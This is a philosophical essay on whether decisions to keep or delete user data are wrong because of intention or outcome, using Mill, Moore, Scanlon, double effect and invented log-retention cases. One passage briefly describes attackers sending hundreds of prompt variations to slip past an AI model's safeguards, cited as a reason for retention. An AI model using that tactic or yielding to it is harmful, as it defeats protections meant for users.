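# Intention or outcome: what makes a decision to keep or delete user data wrong

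## What exactly is judged when keeping or deleting user data is called unethical?

A retention decision is a choice about whether a service keeps data on its users, shortens the retention period, deletes the data or never records it. The choice may be deliberate, or it may be a default that an engineer set years ago and nobody has reviewed since. Moral philosophers disagree about what could make such a choice wrong. Some judge it by its results, some by what the decider was trying to do, and others hold that storing information about people can wrong them regardless of either. The dispute is much older than computers, and it arises whenever someone means well but does harm, or tries to do harm and fails. Retention is an awkward test case because the records are often stored for a while and then deleted with no visible effect.

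Most of these records are logs. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, defines a log as a record of events within an organisation's computing assets. Only some logs matter for the ethics of user data, namely stored records of what a user did or said on a service, such as a search query, a login time or the text of a conversation with a chatbot.

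### Why services keep logs and why they delete them

The most common reason to keep logs is so that engineers can find out why something broke. Scarfone and Souppaya list operational problems alongside security incidents, fraud and policy breaches as things an organisation can catch early by monitoring its logs. Google (2007) defended keeping search logs on similar grounds, saying it needed them to improve its search algorithms, repel attacks, fight click fraud and spam, and answer valid legal orders. It conceded that shorter retention periods are better for privacy, but held that security, innovation and compliance need longer ones. A service that sells adverts also has reason to keep records of who saw and clicked them. Google now removes part of the internet address from the advertising data in its server logs after nine months, and the cookie information after 18 months.

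Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required business customers who previously had nothing stored to accept 30 days of retention if they want the company's most capable models. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards.

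Training new models calls for much longer retention. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if a consumer allows their use in training. It may keep chats that its automated systems flag as violations for up to two years, and their safety scores for up to seven. If a user deletes an ordinary chat, the company removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. The company therefore makes several retention decisions about the same kind of data, each for its own reason.

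The law sometimes determines whether a company keeps or deletes user data. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and others suing the company wanted them preserved. OpenAI fought the order, and its duty to retain new data ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The order did not affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

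Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives mostly practical reasons for deleting data. Old records go out of date, and staff may act on them by mistake. Storage and security cost money. People have a right to ask what an organisation holds on them, and old data makes those requests harder to answer. The ICO also tells organisations not to keep data indefinitely "just in case", and says that how long they keep it should depend on what it is for. A bank may need several weeks of footage from a cash machine, because a fraud victim may not notice until the statement arrives. A pub needs to keep footage for less time, because trouble there comes to light quickly. Deleting data also prevents it from being stolen from the service later.

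Defaults deserve the same scrutiny as deliberate choices. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it or a workspace policy removes it, so the retention period has no set end for a user who never thinks about it. According to the ICO's *Retention* guidance, an organisation with no retention schedule may hold information longer than it needs because nobody has asked whether to keep it.

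### Intention, motive, stated purpose and foresight

An intention is what the agent aims at, whether as an end or as a means. A motive is the desire or concern that leads the agent to adopt that aim. Mill drew this distinction in a footnote to *Utilitarianism*, replying to J. Llewellyn Davies. Davies had imagined a tyrant who saves his enemy from drowning in order to torture him, and thought the case proved that the rightness of a rescue depends on its motive. Mill replied that the tyrant's intention differs from an ordinary rescuer's, because pulling the man out of the water is only the first step of a far worse act. Mill thought that motive, the feeling behind the will, affects our opinion of the person but not the morality of the act when it leaves the act unchanged.

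Two engineers who keep logs to trace faults have the same intention but different motives if one does it out of pride in the product and the other out of fear of his boss. The intention is different when a manager keeps identical logs in order to have something to hold over users. *Intention* (Anscombe, 1963) notes that popular usage does not separate motive and intention so sharply, and that "motive" is the wider notion. Someone who complains of a company's "bad motives" may well be talking about its aims.

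An agent can foresee a result without aiming at it. Such a result is now usually called a foreseen side effect. Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, called it "obliquely" intentional. His example was the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, the death was obliquely intentional. If he killed the king in order to rob the body, the death was directly intentional, as a means. If he killed him out of hatred and for nothing further, it was directly intentional, as an end.

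The adverb "intentionally" can be confusing because it also covers some harm that a person foresees but does not intend. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) is a man who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. Similarly, a firm that keeps logs to trace faults, while expecting a few employees to snoop in them, knowingly exposes its users but does not necessarily aim at the snooping.

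A stated purpose is the reason an organisation publicly gives for keeping data. Anthropic's stated purpose for its 30-day rule, for example, is to detect misuse. A stated purpose has legal weight because data protection law restricts later uses that are incompatible with it (the rule of purpose limitation). But it may differ from the organisation's intention, since two firms could publish the same purpose, one sincerely and the other to hide its real reason.

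### Which outcome?

The actual outcome of a retention decision is whatever in fact follows from it. The expected outcome is the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability on the evidence available at the time. Some made-up figures show how far apart these can be. A service considers keeping logs for 90 days. It puts a one-in-ten chance on a serious fault that the logs would help to repair, a benefit to users of 500,000 units, and a one-in-a-thousand chance on a theft that would cost them 10 million units. The expected outcome of keeping the logs is then

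0.1 × 500,000 − 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 50,000 − 10,000 = +40,000 units.

If neither the fault nor the theft occurs, the actual outcome is zero. If the theft occurs and the fault does not, the actual outcome is minus 10 million. The expected outcome is 40,000 in both cases, because later events don't change what the evidence supported when the decision was made.

Foreseeable outcomes are those the decider could have foreseen, whether or not they did. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he isn't paying attention. He could have foreseen that they would get sick, but he didn't. His wife Carol notices the rot and serves the meat anyway, hoping for the best, so she foresees the danger without intending the illness. Their son Don feeds the meat to his sister, knowing too little about food to foresee that it will probably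 make her sick. A server administrator who never checks whether the log store is open to the internet is like Bob. One who knows it is open and leaves it that way to save a day's work is like Carol. A trainee who has never heard that this could happen is like Don.

### Three verdicts in one word

"Unethical" can mean that the firm's act was morally impermissible. It can also mean that the people who did it deserve blame, or that they are bad people, habitually callous or dishonest. Everyday criticism mixes these judgments, but facts that support one may not support another.

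The difference between wrongness and blame is clearest when harm is unforeseeable. Some utilitarians accept that an act with terrible and unforeseeable results was wrong, but hold that the agent is not to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "blameless wrongdoing". Brink and Nelkin describe being blameworthy as being worthy of blame, but point out that a person can be blameworthy even when it would be inappropriate to blame them. Judging someone's character is different again, since a decent administrator can be careless one afternoon. Still, character may be what many people are really assessing. The psychology paper *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* draws on virtue ethics for an account in which the unit of moral evaluation is the individual rather than the act.

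The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's leading idea in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) is that people confuse the question whether an act is permissible with the question whether the agent decided well. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, recounts the example of a mafioso who, for once, pays for his meal, purely to show off and with no thought for what he owes his host. If one onlooker says the man did nothing wrong and another says his behaviour was contemptible, they seem to disagree, but both can be right. He owed the money and paid it, so the act was permissible, but his reasons for paying showed no respect for the host. People could seem to disagree in the same way about a company director who deletes chats on the promised date only because the deletion will embarrass a rival colleague. Lillehammer doubts that every dispute about intention can be resolved this way.

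### Four invented cases

In each of the following invented cases, a chat service with one million users keeps their conversations for 90 days and then deletes them. The storage and safeguards are the same in every case. The cases differ in why the service keeps the conversations and what happens to them.

| Why the service keeps the logs | Nobody reads them before deletion | Thieves steal and publish them before anyone at the firm has read them |
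|---|---|---|
| To trace faults | Case A | Case B |
| So that managers can gain leverage over users | Case C | Case D |

Comparing A with C, or B with D, isolates intention because the aim changes while the result stays the same. Comparing A with B, or C with D, isolates outcome. The firms in A and B acted in the same way, so anyone who judges B's managers more harshly accepts some form of moral luck, the idea that moral assessment can depend on something outside the agent's control. In B a well-meant decision ends in disaster, while in C a malicious one causes no harm, so judging by results alone ranks the two in the opposite order from judging by aims alone.

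A and C have the same actual outcomes, but their expected outcomes may differ, so they match less closely than they appear to in the table. Managers who want leverage are more likely to open the logs and use them, so C was probably the more dangerous policy when the decision was made. According to Lillehammer, Scanlon calls this the "predictive significance" of intention. Because of it, even someone who cares only about consequences has a reason to ask what the managers wanted. To test whether intention matters in its own right, one has to assume that the risk to users was equal too. In case D, the managers never get their leverage, and users suffer a harm that nobody at the firm intended.

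It is also disputable whether A and C contain the same act. Gibbard recalls in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts* that W. D. Ross proposed in 1930 to use "act" for what a person does and "action" for the same deed taken together with its motive. On that usage, both firms perform the same act, keeping conversations for 90 days, and only their actions differ. Mill's reply about the tyrant suggests instead that if storage in C is the first step of a plan to coerce people, the managers there are already doing something different from those in A.

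### Three families of answers

Consequentialist accounts judge an act only by its consequences. In the classic utilitarian version, an act is right if and only if it maximises the good, so the 90-day policy is right only if no alternative the firm had, including a 30-day policy and no logs at all, would have done more good. PhilPapers' *Varieties of Consequentialism* distinguishes views that rank outcomes by their actual value from views that rank them by their expected value. On the actual-value view, the theft in B can make the firm's decision wrong. On the expected-value view, A and B must get the same verdict because the firm had the same evidence in both.

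On intention-based accounts, an agent's aim can make an act impermissible even where another agent could permissibly bring about the same result. The best-known version, the doctrine of double effect, holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect that it would be wrong to cause as a means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the intended good must also be in proportion to the harm. On these accounts, the important difference is between the rows of the table, A and B versus C and D.

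Rights-based accounts begin with what users can claim against whoever holds their data. Mittelstadt (2015), in *Government "only" retaining online metadata still presents a privacy risk*, took this approach to an Australian law that made telecoms companies keep records of the time, place and duration of communications for two years. Mittelstadt argued that individuals have a right to privacy and that any violation needs a competing interest to justify it. If storing conversations infringes that right, it does so in all four cases, before any theft and whether or not anyone reads them. The firm's purpose can still matter to whether the infringement is justified. Tracing faults might justify 90 days of storage, but gaining leverage over users hardly could.

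## Can what happens later make the decision wrong?

In cases A and B, a firm keeps conversations to trace faults, but thieves publish them only in B. A consequentialist who judges by actual results may have to call the decision right in A and wrong in B. G. E. Moore defended verdicts of this kind in 1912. He held that an act is right only if no alternative would have had better total consequences, including effects nobody could have foreseen. Broad (1914) compared this view with Bertrand Russell's theory, which judged acts by their probable consequences, and found Moore's simpler but "at first sight, much more paradoxical".

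In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice meets a runaway teenager who wants to go home, and buys the teenager a bus ticket. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. If actual consequences determine whether an act is wrong, Alice acted wrongly, which is paradoxical. Moore thought that people in such cases act wrongly but are not to blame, and that people can also act rightly and still be to blame. For example, if a manager keeps every log against the security team's advice, and the logs happen to expose a dangerous fault, the manager may have done the right thing and still deserve severe condemnation for it.

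Graham gives a more recent and more guarded defence in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, which argues for objectivism, the view that whether an act is wrong depends entirely on how the world is and not at all on how it seems to the agent. Moore was an objectivist, but an objectivist need not be a consequentialist. In Graham's main example, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez find a wallet. She has no way of knowing that somebody has wired the switch to a bomb, which kills twenty people. An objectivist says that Chen acted wrongly but is blameless, and that such cases are not unusual. If I walk out of a cloakroom with your jacket because it looks exactly like mine, I have infringed your right to it even though nobody should resent me. Chen would even have deserved blame for refusing to flip the switch, since as far as she knew, flipping it would only have helped.

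The jacket example is persuasive because the owner has a claim to the jacket whatever anyone else knows. This helps an objectivist who believes in such claims, but it helps Moore less, because on his theory the owner's claim could matter only through its effect on the total good.

### The doctor and the miners

Alice and Chen don't suspect the danger, but Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, described a doctor who knows exactly what she doesn't know. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, retells the case with numbers. Dr Jill has three treatments for her patient John. Treatment B will certainly cure him, with some uncomfortable side effects. One of A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which.

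To compare the options, consequentialists such as Jackson use expected value. If an act *a* has possible outcomes O₁ to Oₙ, then

EV(*a*) = V(O₁) × Pr(O₁ | *a*) + … + V(Oₙ) × Pr(Oₙ | *a*),

where V(O₁) is how good the first outcome would be and Pr(O₁ | *a*) is its probability if the agent does *a*. As Feldman points out, the name is slightly misleading, because the expected value need not be a value that anyone expects. Treatment A has an expected value of zero although neither of its possible outcomes is worth zero.

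| Option | Possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| Treatment B | +75 for certain | +75 |
| Treatment C | +100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| No treatment | −50 for certain | −50 |

On the expected-outcome view, Jill ought to prescribe B, but on the actual-outcome view she ought to prescribe whichever of A and C is the harmless cure. Prescribing B is therefore wrong on the actual-outcome view, and Jill knows this before she writes the prescription. Yet a doctor who gambled on A would horrify most people, even if John was in perfect health the next day.

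Derek Parfit put forward a case with the same structure in 1988, and Donald Regan had discussed a similar one in 1980. In the version in *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić, 2013), ten miners are stuck together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. If the rescuers block the miners' shaft, all ten live, but if they block the other one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water half fills both shafts and drowns only the miner lowest down. If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking either one means five expected deaths (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10), while blocking neither means one.

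Most people conclude that the rescuers should block neither shaft. But it also sounds true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it follows that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the first conclusion. To avoid the contradiction, Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane give up a basic rule of logic for such sentences, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". Andrić's less drastic solution is to treat "We ought to block A if they are in A" as true only as a claim about what would be best to happen, in the sense in which an earthquake ought not to have happened. It is false as a claim about what the rescuers should do. If the rescuers block A on a guess and save everyone, they have still taken an irresponsible risk with ten lives,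 and Andrić thinks we would still call the act wrong after learning where the miners were.

Andrić admits that not every case goes this way. Oedipus killed a man and married a woman without knowing that they were his father and mother, and when he learned the truth he judged that he had acted wrongly all along. Perhaps the difference is that Oedipus had misleading evidence, whereas the rescuers knew that they were guessing. A firm that keeps logs while knowing that thieves sometimes break in is more like the rescuers, while a firm whose supplier lied to it about software that secretly records passwords is more like Oedipus.

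Moore's distinction between wrongness and blame lets objectivists say that the lucky rescuers did the right thing and deserve blame for it. Andrić objects that people are blameworthy only for what they ought not to have done, but concedes that this principle is disputed, and Moore and Graham reject it. The miners case causes more trouble for Graham's response to another challenge. Some philosophers think that the two camps are merely using "wrong" in two senses. Graham replies that only one sense is at issue, the one that concerns a conscientious person who asks "What would be wrong for me to do?" But a conscientious rescuer blocks neither shaft. According to Muñoz and Spencer's *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, she ought subjectively to do what she knows is objectively wrong. If she cares only about avoiding wrongdoing, it is odd that she picks the one option she knows is wrong. An objectivist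 can answer that some wrongs are worse than others, and that she accepts the certainty of a small wrong to avoid the risk of an enormous one.

### The same choice with logs

Suppose a firm must choose its logging policy for the coming year. It can keep full logs, short pseudonymised logs, or no logs. The pseudonymised logs replace users' names with codes, and the firm soon deletes them. There is a 2% chance that thieves will get into the firm's systems, whichever policy it chooses. The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars and cover the gains and losses of everyone affected, including users.

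| Policy | No theft (98%) | Theft (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | +1.4 | −48.6 | +0.4 |
| Short pseudonymised logs | +1.0 | −4.0 | +0.9 |
| No logs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two expected values come from these sums:

Full logs: 0.98 × 1.4 + 0.02 × (−48.6) = 1.372 − 0.972 = +0.4

Short logs: 0.98 × 1.0 + 0.02 × (−4.0) = 0.98 − 0.08 = +0.9

Suppose the firm chooses full logs in January. On the actual-outcome view, that decision was right if no theft occurs by the end of December, because either of the other policies would have done worse. If thieves come on 30 December, the same decision was the worst of the three, and the firm should have recorded nothing. Short logs correspond to Dr Jill's treatment B. They have the highest expected value, but full logs do better in a year without theft and no logs do better in a year with one. A firm that chooses short logs is therefore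 certain to act wrongly on the actual-outcome view.

We can measure the size of a wrong by the policy's shortfall, which is the gap between its result and the best available result. Short logs have a shortfall of 0.4 without a theft and 4.0 with one, so their expected shortfall is 0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 4.0 = 0.472. The expected shortfall is 0.02 × 48.6 = 0.972 for full logs and 0.98 × 1.4 = 1.372 for no logs. An objectivist who wants to minimize expected wrongdoing therefore also chooses short logs. The policy with the smallest expected shortfall is always the one with the greatest expected value. Both camps can therefore give the firm the same advice before the event, though they disagree about what to call the decision afterwards.

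The advice depends on the chance of a theft. If that chance is *p*, the expected value is 1.4 − 50*p* for full logs and 1.0 − 5*p* for short logs.

| Chance of theft | Full logs | Short logs | No logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +1.35 | +0.995 | 0 |
| 2% | +0.4 | +0.9 | 0 |
| 10% | −3.6 | +0.5 | 0 |

Keeping full logs is the best choice at 0.1%. At 10%, short logs are best, and full logs are far worse than keeping nothing. The best choice switches from full to short logs at about 0.9%, where the two are equal, and above 20% the firm should keep no logs.

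The actual-outcome view can call the firm's choice the best available only if we know what would have happened under the policies it did not choose. The table stipulates this, but in real life thieves may choose targets that have something worth stealing. If a firm keeps no logs and nobody breaks in, there may be no fact about whether somebody would have broken in if it had kept full logs. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that the foundations of objective consequentialism are "highly dubious" and considers three ways to rescue it. One is to count only short-term consequences under fairly unspecific descriptions. The other two understand consequences through probabilities, either objective or based on evidence, which brings objective consequentialism much closer to its rival.

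### Can anyone follow a rule about actual results?

In January nobody at the firm knows which column of the table will match the year ahead. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) bases an argument on this kind of ignorance and the principle that "ought" implies "can". She cannot beat the chess champion Karpov, even though some sequence of moves would win and nothing physically stops her from playing it. She argues that people likewise cannot produce the best consequences available to them, because they don't know which acts would do it, and so it is false that they ought to.

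In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Qizilbash (1999) describes the main defence, which is to restate the theory so that it applies only to actions that people can perform. The firm can keep full logs or keep none. In a year without theft, it ought to keep full logs, and it can do so. It can't knowingly pick the best policy, but the restated theory doesn't require that. Qizilbash thinks that arguments from "ought implies can" discredit even the restated theory, but also that they cause problems for a similarly restated version of subjective consequentialism. If that is right, Howard-Snyder's principle gives the firm no clear reason to prefer one theory to the other.

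A more popular reply separates what makes an act right from how people should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with investing. An investment is good because of its total return, but the best way to choose one may be to buy an index fund, which spreads the money across a whole market. In the earlier table, short logs correspond to the index fund. Someone who holds the actual-outcome view can tell the firm to choose short logs as a method, while still holding that a policy is right because of how things turn out.

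This package is meant to help ordinary people, who can't work out actual consequences, but Feldman argues that they are even less able to work out expected value. Dr Jill would have to list all her alternatives, every possible outcome of each, and the value and probability of every outcome, and then calculate the expected value of each alternative. Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs on one American website, not counting different doses and combinations. A firm's options multiply in the same way, since it can choose how many days to keep each field of each log.

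Nobody could do all that, but the firm may not have to. In the example, it doesn't need to know whether the chance of theft is 2% or 12%, because short logs are better at any chance between 0.9% and 20%. The answer depends more on how bad a theft would be. If each theft did only a fifth of the damage, full logs would be worth 1.4 − 0.2 = +1.2 and short ones 1.0 − 0.02 = +0.98, so full logs would be better. Feldman's complaint is most convincing here, because a firm can count past break-ins, but there is no obvious way to put a number on the harm to a user whose private conversations become public.

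Graham is skeptical of the demand that a moral theory give guidance, and asks in what sense a theory must be usable, and by whom. The question is fair, but one obvious answer to "by whom" is the people who set retention periods. They need a standard when they set those periods, before they know the outcome, and the actual-outcome view can supply one only by relying on probabilities.

### Whose probabilities?

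A product manager thinks the chance of theft is 0.1% and hasn't opened the security team's report, which puts it at 10%. Graham distinguishes people who think wrongness depends on the agent's beliefs from those who think it depends on the agent's evidence. Keeping full logs is the right choice given the manager's beliefs, but a terrible one given the evidence in the report. Beliefs are a poor standard here because a manager could make almost any policy permissible by being optimistic enough. Evidence is a better standard, but using it requires deciding whether an unread report is part of the manager's evidence, and what to do about a report that nobody commissioned.

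The expected-outcome view can deal with the missing report by treating investigation as one more option. Suppose that the firm's 2% is really an average of two possibilities. There is a 19% chance that its log store has a serious flaw, in which case theft has a 10% probability, and an 81% chance that the store is sound, in which case theft has a probability of 0.1%. An audit would reveal which. If the store turned out to be flawed, the firm would keep short logs, worth +0.5, and if it turned out to be sound the firm would keep full logs, worth +1.35. Deciding after an audit is therefore worth

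0.19 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.35 ≈ +1.19,

compared with +0.9 for choosing short logs without one. Any audit that costs less than about $290,000 is worth paying for. A firm that skips a cheap audit and then does the best it can with its poor information has already made a bad decision, and it made that decision before any thief arrived.

On these figures, learning of a theft raises the probability that the store was flawed from 19% to about 96%, because nearly all thefts happen to flawed stores. A reviewer can therefore reasonably suspect that somebody neglected security, and has reason to check what the firm knew or could easily have found out. Marking the decision down merely because it ended badly would be what psychologists call outcome bias.

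### Uses that nobody can foresee

Later uses of stored data are harder to think about than theft within a year, because the data can last for decades and people may use it in ways that nobody has yet imagined. Feldman's example of Dr Jill is a comic version of this problem. She prescribes aspirin, and her patient feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. But one of the child's victims would otherwise have become even worse.

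James Lenman based a general argument against consequentialism on our ignorance of such effects. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online reply that shares the title of Lenman's article, reduces the argument to three premises: we have no idea what the long-run effects of our actions will be, so we have no idea what reasons for action consequentialism gives us, but an adequate ethical theory has to guide us. If Lenman is right, the +0.4 and +0.9 in the log example are irrelevant, because the first year's effects are a tiny part of the total.

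The natural response, according to *The Cluelessness Objection*, is again to promote expected value rather than actual value. If we have no more reason to expect a distant catastrophe from keeping a log than from deleting it, the distant effects add the same amount to the expected value of each option, and the short logs still have the higher expected value. Moore cannot give this response, because on his view the catastrophe counts if it happens. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) adds the statistical point that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though nobody can trace every effect of a single act. A firm could apply this by looking at what happened to similar stores of data in the past, instead of trying to predict what will happen to its own.

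Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, describes cases where the distant effects don't fully cancel. In these cases there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects and other specific reasons to expect bad ones, and the two sets of reasons are too different to weigh against each other. Old chat logs fit this description. Researchers might use them to spot the first signs of an epidemic, and a later government might use them to find its critics. Each use depends on its own chain of events, so no symmetry justifies calling them equally likely. If the long-run uses of full logs could reasonably add anything between −2 and +2 million to their expected value, the 0.5 million lead that short logs had over them doesn't show that short logs are the better choice.

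Some consequentialists accept that we are ignorant of the consequences of our acts but deny that this refutes their theory. In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) compares this ignorance to scepticism about the external world. We may be unable to know what the world is like, but that is no reason to think it doesn't exist. Dorsey argues that being unable to know the consequences is no better a reason to think that they don't determine what is right. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* similarly holds that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether we can track it. Both replies may save consequentialism as a theory of rightness, but they don't help a firm decide how long to keep its chats.

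The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a way to limit which consequences count, which it says nobody has yet developed. In law, somebody else's free choice can break the causal chain between an act and a later harm. If I give a friend steak knives and their pattern reminds her of something terrible her husband did, so that she stabs him, my gift did not legally cause his death. A consequentialist could count only the effects that an act causes in this sense. The harm in case B would then not count against the firm, because the thieves freely chose to steal, and the firm's decision would get the same verdict as in A. But the risk of theft, which locks and passwords exist to reduce, would not count either. Thieves always act by free choice, so a theft would not count against a firm even if it had left its log store open to the internet.

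### What a total can hide

Very different harms could add up to the $50 million cost of a theft of full logs. If the service has a million users, each might lose $50 in time and trouble. Or fifty users might each suffer a harm that we price at $1 million, such as a violent former husband finding a woman's new address in the logs, while everybody else loses nothing. Either way, full logs have an expected value of +0.4, and the benefit is $1.40 per user from a service that breaks down a little less often. Many people who would accept the risk of the first kind of theft would refuse to expose fifty people to the second for such a small convenience.

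Some consequentialists, called prioritarians, give extra weight to people who are worse off rather than simply adding up gains and losses. If the losses in a theft count double, the value of keeping full logs falls to 1.4 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.6 and that of short logs only to 1.0 − 0.02 × 10 = +0.8, so keeping full logs becomes worse than keeping nothing. The weight of two is invented, like everything else in the example, and a firm that wanted full logs could argue for a lower one.

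A stricter rule, that no number of small conveniences ever outweighs a grave harm to one person, would forbid almost all record-keeping if it also covered risks of harm. Even short logs carry some chance of a grave harm, as does nearly everything a large company does. Defenders of the rule might ignore any risk below some threshold, say 0.1%. But then a firm could split its logs among fifty data stores, each with a 0.04% chance of a theft that ruins somebody's life. Each store would pass the test, although together they carry a risk of about 2%.

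### What is left for intention

On both versions of consequentialism, the aim behind a retention decision cannot by itself make the decision right or wrong, but it can change the estimate of what will happen. This is the predictive significance that Scanlon ascribes to intention. For example, the full-log policy at a 2% risk of theft has an expected value of +0.4 when engineers keep the logs to trace faults. If managers instead keep them to gain leverage over users, and this adds a 5% chance of blackmail doing $20 million of harm, the expected value falls by 1.0 to −0.6, which makes the policy worse than keeping nothing. If an outside control made blackmail impossible and changed nothing else, the expected value would return to +0.4 and the managers' aim would no longer count against the policy.

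People's aims are also evidence of how they will act later. The managers who failed to get their leverage this year will probably set the retention period next year, so users have good reason to want them replaced even if nothing has gone wrong. Moore argued similarly that a bad motive tends to produce wrong acts, even if it produced a right one this time, and that it may also be bad in itself.

Moore thought that motives matter to blame as well, because blaming someone is a further act with consequences. One reason to blame people is to stop them from doing the same thing again. An engineer who kept too much data out of eagerness to fix a fault may need only a reminder, while a manager who wanted material for blackmail needs a stronger deterrent. Moore did not claim that deterrence was the only reason to blame people, and it can't be if ordinary ideas about what people deserve are right.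 A manager who retires the day after setting up the blackmail scheme can't do it again, but few people would think he deserves less blame for that reason.

Andrić's principle that people are blameworthy only for what they ought not to have done creates a further difficulty for consequentialists. If the managers who sought leverage chose the policy with the highest expected value, a consequentialist has to call their decision right, and then it seems that nobody can blame them for it. A consequentialist can reject the principle, as Moore did, or say that we blame the managers for their scheme and the character behind it, not for storing the data.

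## Can intention make one of two identical decisions wrong?

Unlike consequentialists, defenders of the doctrine of double effect can call it wrong to keep logs for leverage over users even if no other policy has a higher expected value. The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker if he aims only at saving his own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a 1949 version by Joseph Mangan, on which a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

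1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Michael Walzer argued that agents must also try to keep the harm small, even if this means accepting more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit. A harm doesn't become acceptable merely because nobody intended it. A doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine cannot excuse herself by saying that she intended only to relieve the pain.

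The standard test of the doctrine of double effect compares two bombers. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, describes two cases that differ only in what the bomber intends. Each man is fighting in a just war, makes the same movements, and drops his bombs on a military facility next to a children's hospital. The bombs destroy both buildings and kill the children, and the bomber's side wins the war. The tactical bomber aims to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten their government into surrendering, and he bombs the facility only because the explosion will be big enough to demolish the hospital. Most people think that the tactical bomber may drop his bombs and the terror bomber may not. Philosophers used to agree that intention explains the difference, but by 2009 McMahan thought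 that probably only a minority of them still accepted the doctrine.

### The doctrine applied to the four cases

Cases A and C need two adjustments before they match the bombers. The terror bomber really does destroy a military facility, so C's logs must be as useful for tracing faults as A's, even though the managers keep them for another reason. The terror bomber also has a just war to win, so C's managers need a good cause. Suppose they plan to threaten well-connected users with publication of their conversations, to make them support a law against online fraud. (Treating the managers' aim as the firm's own is a simplification.)

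In A, keeping conversations for 90 days is indifferent in itself. The engineers aim to repair faults, and the danger to users doesn't help them do so. The remaining condition is proportion. If short pseudonymised logs would serve the engineers nearly as well, keeping full logs fails Walzer's requirement, even if the engineers mean well. In C, the managers' plan works only by frightening users, so it breaks the second and third conditions. On the traditional doctrine, no benefit from the new law could make up for that. So the firm in A may be acting permissibly while the firm in C is not, although this difference doesn't change the users' situation in either case.

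Double effect is harder to apply to cases B and D. The theft is nobody's aim in either case, and D's managers would hate it, because they have no leverage once the secret is public. The harm to D's users is therefore a side effect, as it is in B. A defender of double effect can still condemn D, but only for the failed plan itself, or because such a plan does not justify exposing people to theft. A user whose medical history is now public might find it strange to treat a plan that was never carried out against her as the firm's worst offence.

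### Does the pilot have to look inward?

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks in advance whether he may drop the bombs. Under the doctrine, it seems we must reply that it depends on what he would intend in dropping them. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson wrote. She thought the pilot should look at the facts about the war, the facility and the children, and that his own state of mind does not help settle whether he may drop the bombs.

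McMahan replies that the doctrine doesn't tell anyone to decide by introspection. People who sincerely want to know whether they may do something usually haven't settled on an intention yet, and their conclusion will help form it. A terror bomber who has already made up his mind is instead asking whether he may drop the bombs for the reason he already has. Thomson herself agrees that his reason can't justify killing children. McMahan's reply removes much of the oddness, but it doesn't yet show that a bad reason makes the bombing wrong when a good reason for it also exists.

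Asking about aims doesn't sound odd when the decision is about logs. If a product manager asks the firm's privacy officer whether she may keep conversations for 90 days, the officer will ask "What for?", mainly to find out what the firm will do with them. A pilot's intentions can't change where his bombs fall once he has released them, but managers who keep a log can still decide how to use it.

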